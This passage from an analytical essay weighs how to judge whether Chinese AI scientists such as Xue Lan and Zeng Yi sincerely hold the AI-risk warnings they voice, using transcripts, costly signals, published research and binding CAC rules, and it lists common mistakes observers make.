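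Such comparisons depend on reliable texts. Xue's institute published his Capitol Hill answers as a transcript in I-AIIG's *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026). This version keeps his admission of weaknesses, but it omits the exchange about children and includes a question about the "elephant in the room" that is missing from Pekingnology's transcript. It may be based on notes Xue prepared beforehand.

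Observers can also consider what a speaker risks by making a statement. A professor risks little by calling for international cooperation, since the foreign ministry does the same. Criticism of a funder, or support for a rule that would hurt the speaker's own company, is better evidence of sincerity. Zhipu's chief executive signed the 2024 statement from Beijing, which called for a ban on AI that improves itself without human approval. Signing required no sacrifice from the company at the time. Zhipu now plans to build a self-training model, and how much human approval it keeps in the process will show how much the promise meant.

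Governments also make statements that require little of them. On 20 November 2026, the day after he met Xi in Shenzhen, Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, but neither leader gave up anything that outsiders can identify. China's record of the meeting is short and adds little detail, as jacquesthibs notes.

Published technical work is more convincing than a signature on a statement because it takes time and money, and other researchers can check it. Such work is better evidence of what a scientist cares about than of what the government will do. A lack of publications is harder to interpret. According to Lee, DeepSeek reportedly tests its models for frontier risks without releasing the results, so outsiders can underestimate how much testing Chinese companies do.

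Rules that bind Chinese companies are the best test of influence. The CAC leads in writing and enforcing them, as Sheehan notes, so its regulations deserve more attention than a conference speech. In September 2026 the government was turning its principle of human control into rules that would require AI agents to leave decisions to the user, according to ChinaTechNews' *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (2026). Such rules would be a real step, but they would not show who had persuaded officials. They might also do little about a highly capable model that a company uses only internally.

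### Zeng Yi's record

Zeng is a good case for these tests because he has spoken about human extinction for years, in Chinese and English, to very different audiences.

Yi Zeng gives much the same warning in Chinese as in English. In July 2026 he told the World Peace Forum in Beijing that the risk of AI replacing people and causing their extinction had always existed, almost exactly what he had told the UN Security Council in 2023. The speech alone is weak evidence because the forum has many foreign guests, but the Chinese news site Guancha used the sentence as the headline of its article, *曾毅：AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* (2026). That January, he had also warned about loss of control in *People's Daily*, in a passage that China Daily's editors left out of the English version. These warnings to Chinese readers suggest that he does not talk about extinction mainly to impress foreigners.

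It is less clear whether Zeng takes risks by speaking out. He signed the 2023 call for a pause in training the most powerful models, which would have held back Chinese developers too. His institute also ranked an American company's models as safer than DeepSeek's. But his warnings do not seem to have harmed him, and he has since taken up a named professorship at Renmin University. On Capitol Hill, he praised a new Chinese regulation on chatbots that imitate people, and criticised companies but not the government. His career is therefore stronger evidence that the authorities tolerate talk of extinction than that he takes risks by talking about it.

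Zeng's research strengthens the case that he is sincere. He and his colleagues have published a large test of existing models and an unusual theory of how to make a machine care about people. The theory would be an odd choice for someone who only wanted to please officials, since the government's position is that AI must remain a controllable tool. Zeng told an American audience that he expects people and AI to live as partners. He had also raised the risks of superintelligence in 2019, years before work on the subject led to summit invitations.

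There is much less evidence of Zeng's influence. No binding Chinese rule contains his most distinctive demands, such as proof of safety before anyone builds a superintelligence. The chatbot regulation he praised deals with children and emotional dependence. His record best fits Lee's reading, that of a sincere scientist with a public platform and little visible power over companies. It can't settle the dispute with McGuire, because Zeng does not negotiate for China.

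### Common mistakes

The most common mistake is to treat one scientist's views as the state's. Fox News called Xue and Zeng "officials" because they belong to an expert committee backed by the science ministry. Xue chairs it, which gives him a real connection to the government, but he can't commit a ministry to anything. Hopeful observers make the same mistake when they take Zeng's fears as evidence of Beijing's intentions. MIRI lists statements by Zeng and Xue alongside Xi's as signals "from China".

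Observers also credit a whole panel with views that only some panellists expressed. Broadband Breakfast reported that all four guests agreed that warnings like Hinton's were not overstated. In the transcript, only Tegmark, Zeng and Krueger answered that question. Xue answered a different question from Sanders, about whether countries had worked together effectively. He may well agree with the others, but he did not comment on Hinton's estimate.

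State backing does not prove that a scientist is insincere. Harrigan objected that Tsinghua has direct ties to the Party, but every major Chinese university has such ties, so they don't help observers tell sincere scientists from insincere ones. The ties are still a good reason to check which subjects a scientist avoids and to look for evidence independent of the scientist's own account.

Some observers mistake vagueness for evasion. Logogram reviewed years of remarks by Huang Tiejun, Zhou Bowen and Zhang Bo and found the remarks broadly reasonable but sometimes fuzzy, as if the three had never had to defend their ideas against determined critics. A scientist who gives a muddled answer about superintelligence may be avoiding a political problem, or may not have thought the question through.

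China Media Project warns against the opposite mistake of assuming that a familiar word has a familiar meaning. When Xue told Sanders that China regulates online information for the sake of "social safety", an American parent might have thought of protection from harmful chatbots, but a Chinese regulator would also have thought of political dissent.
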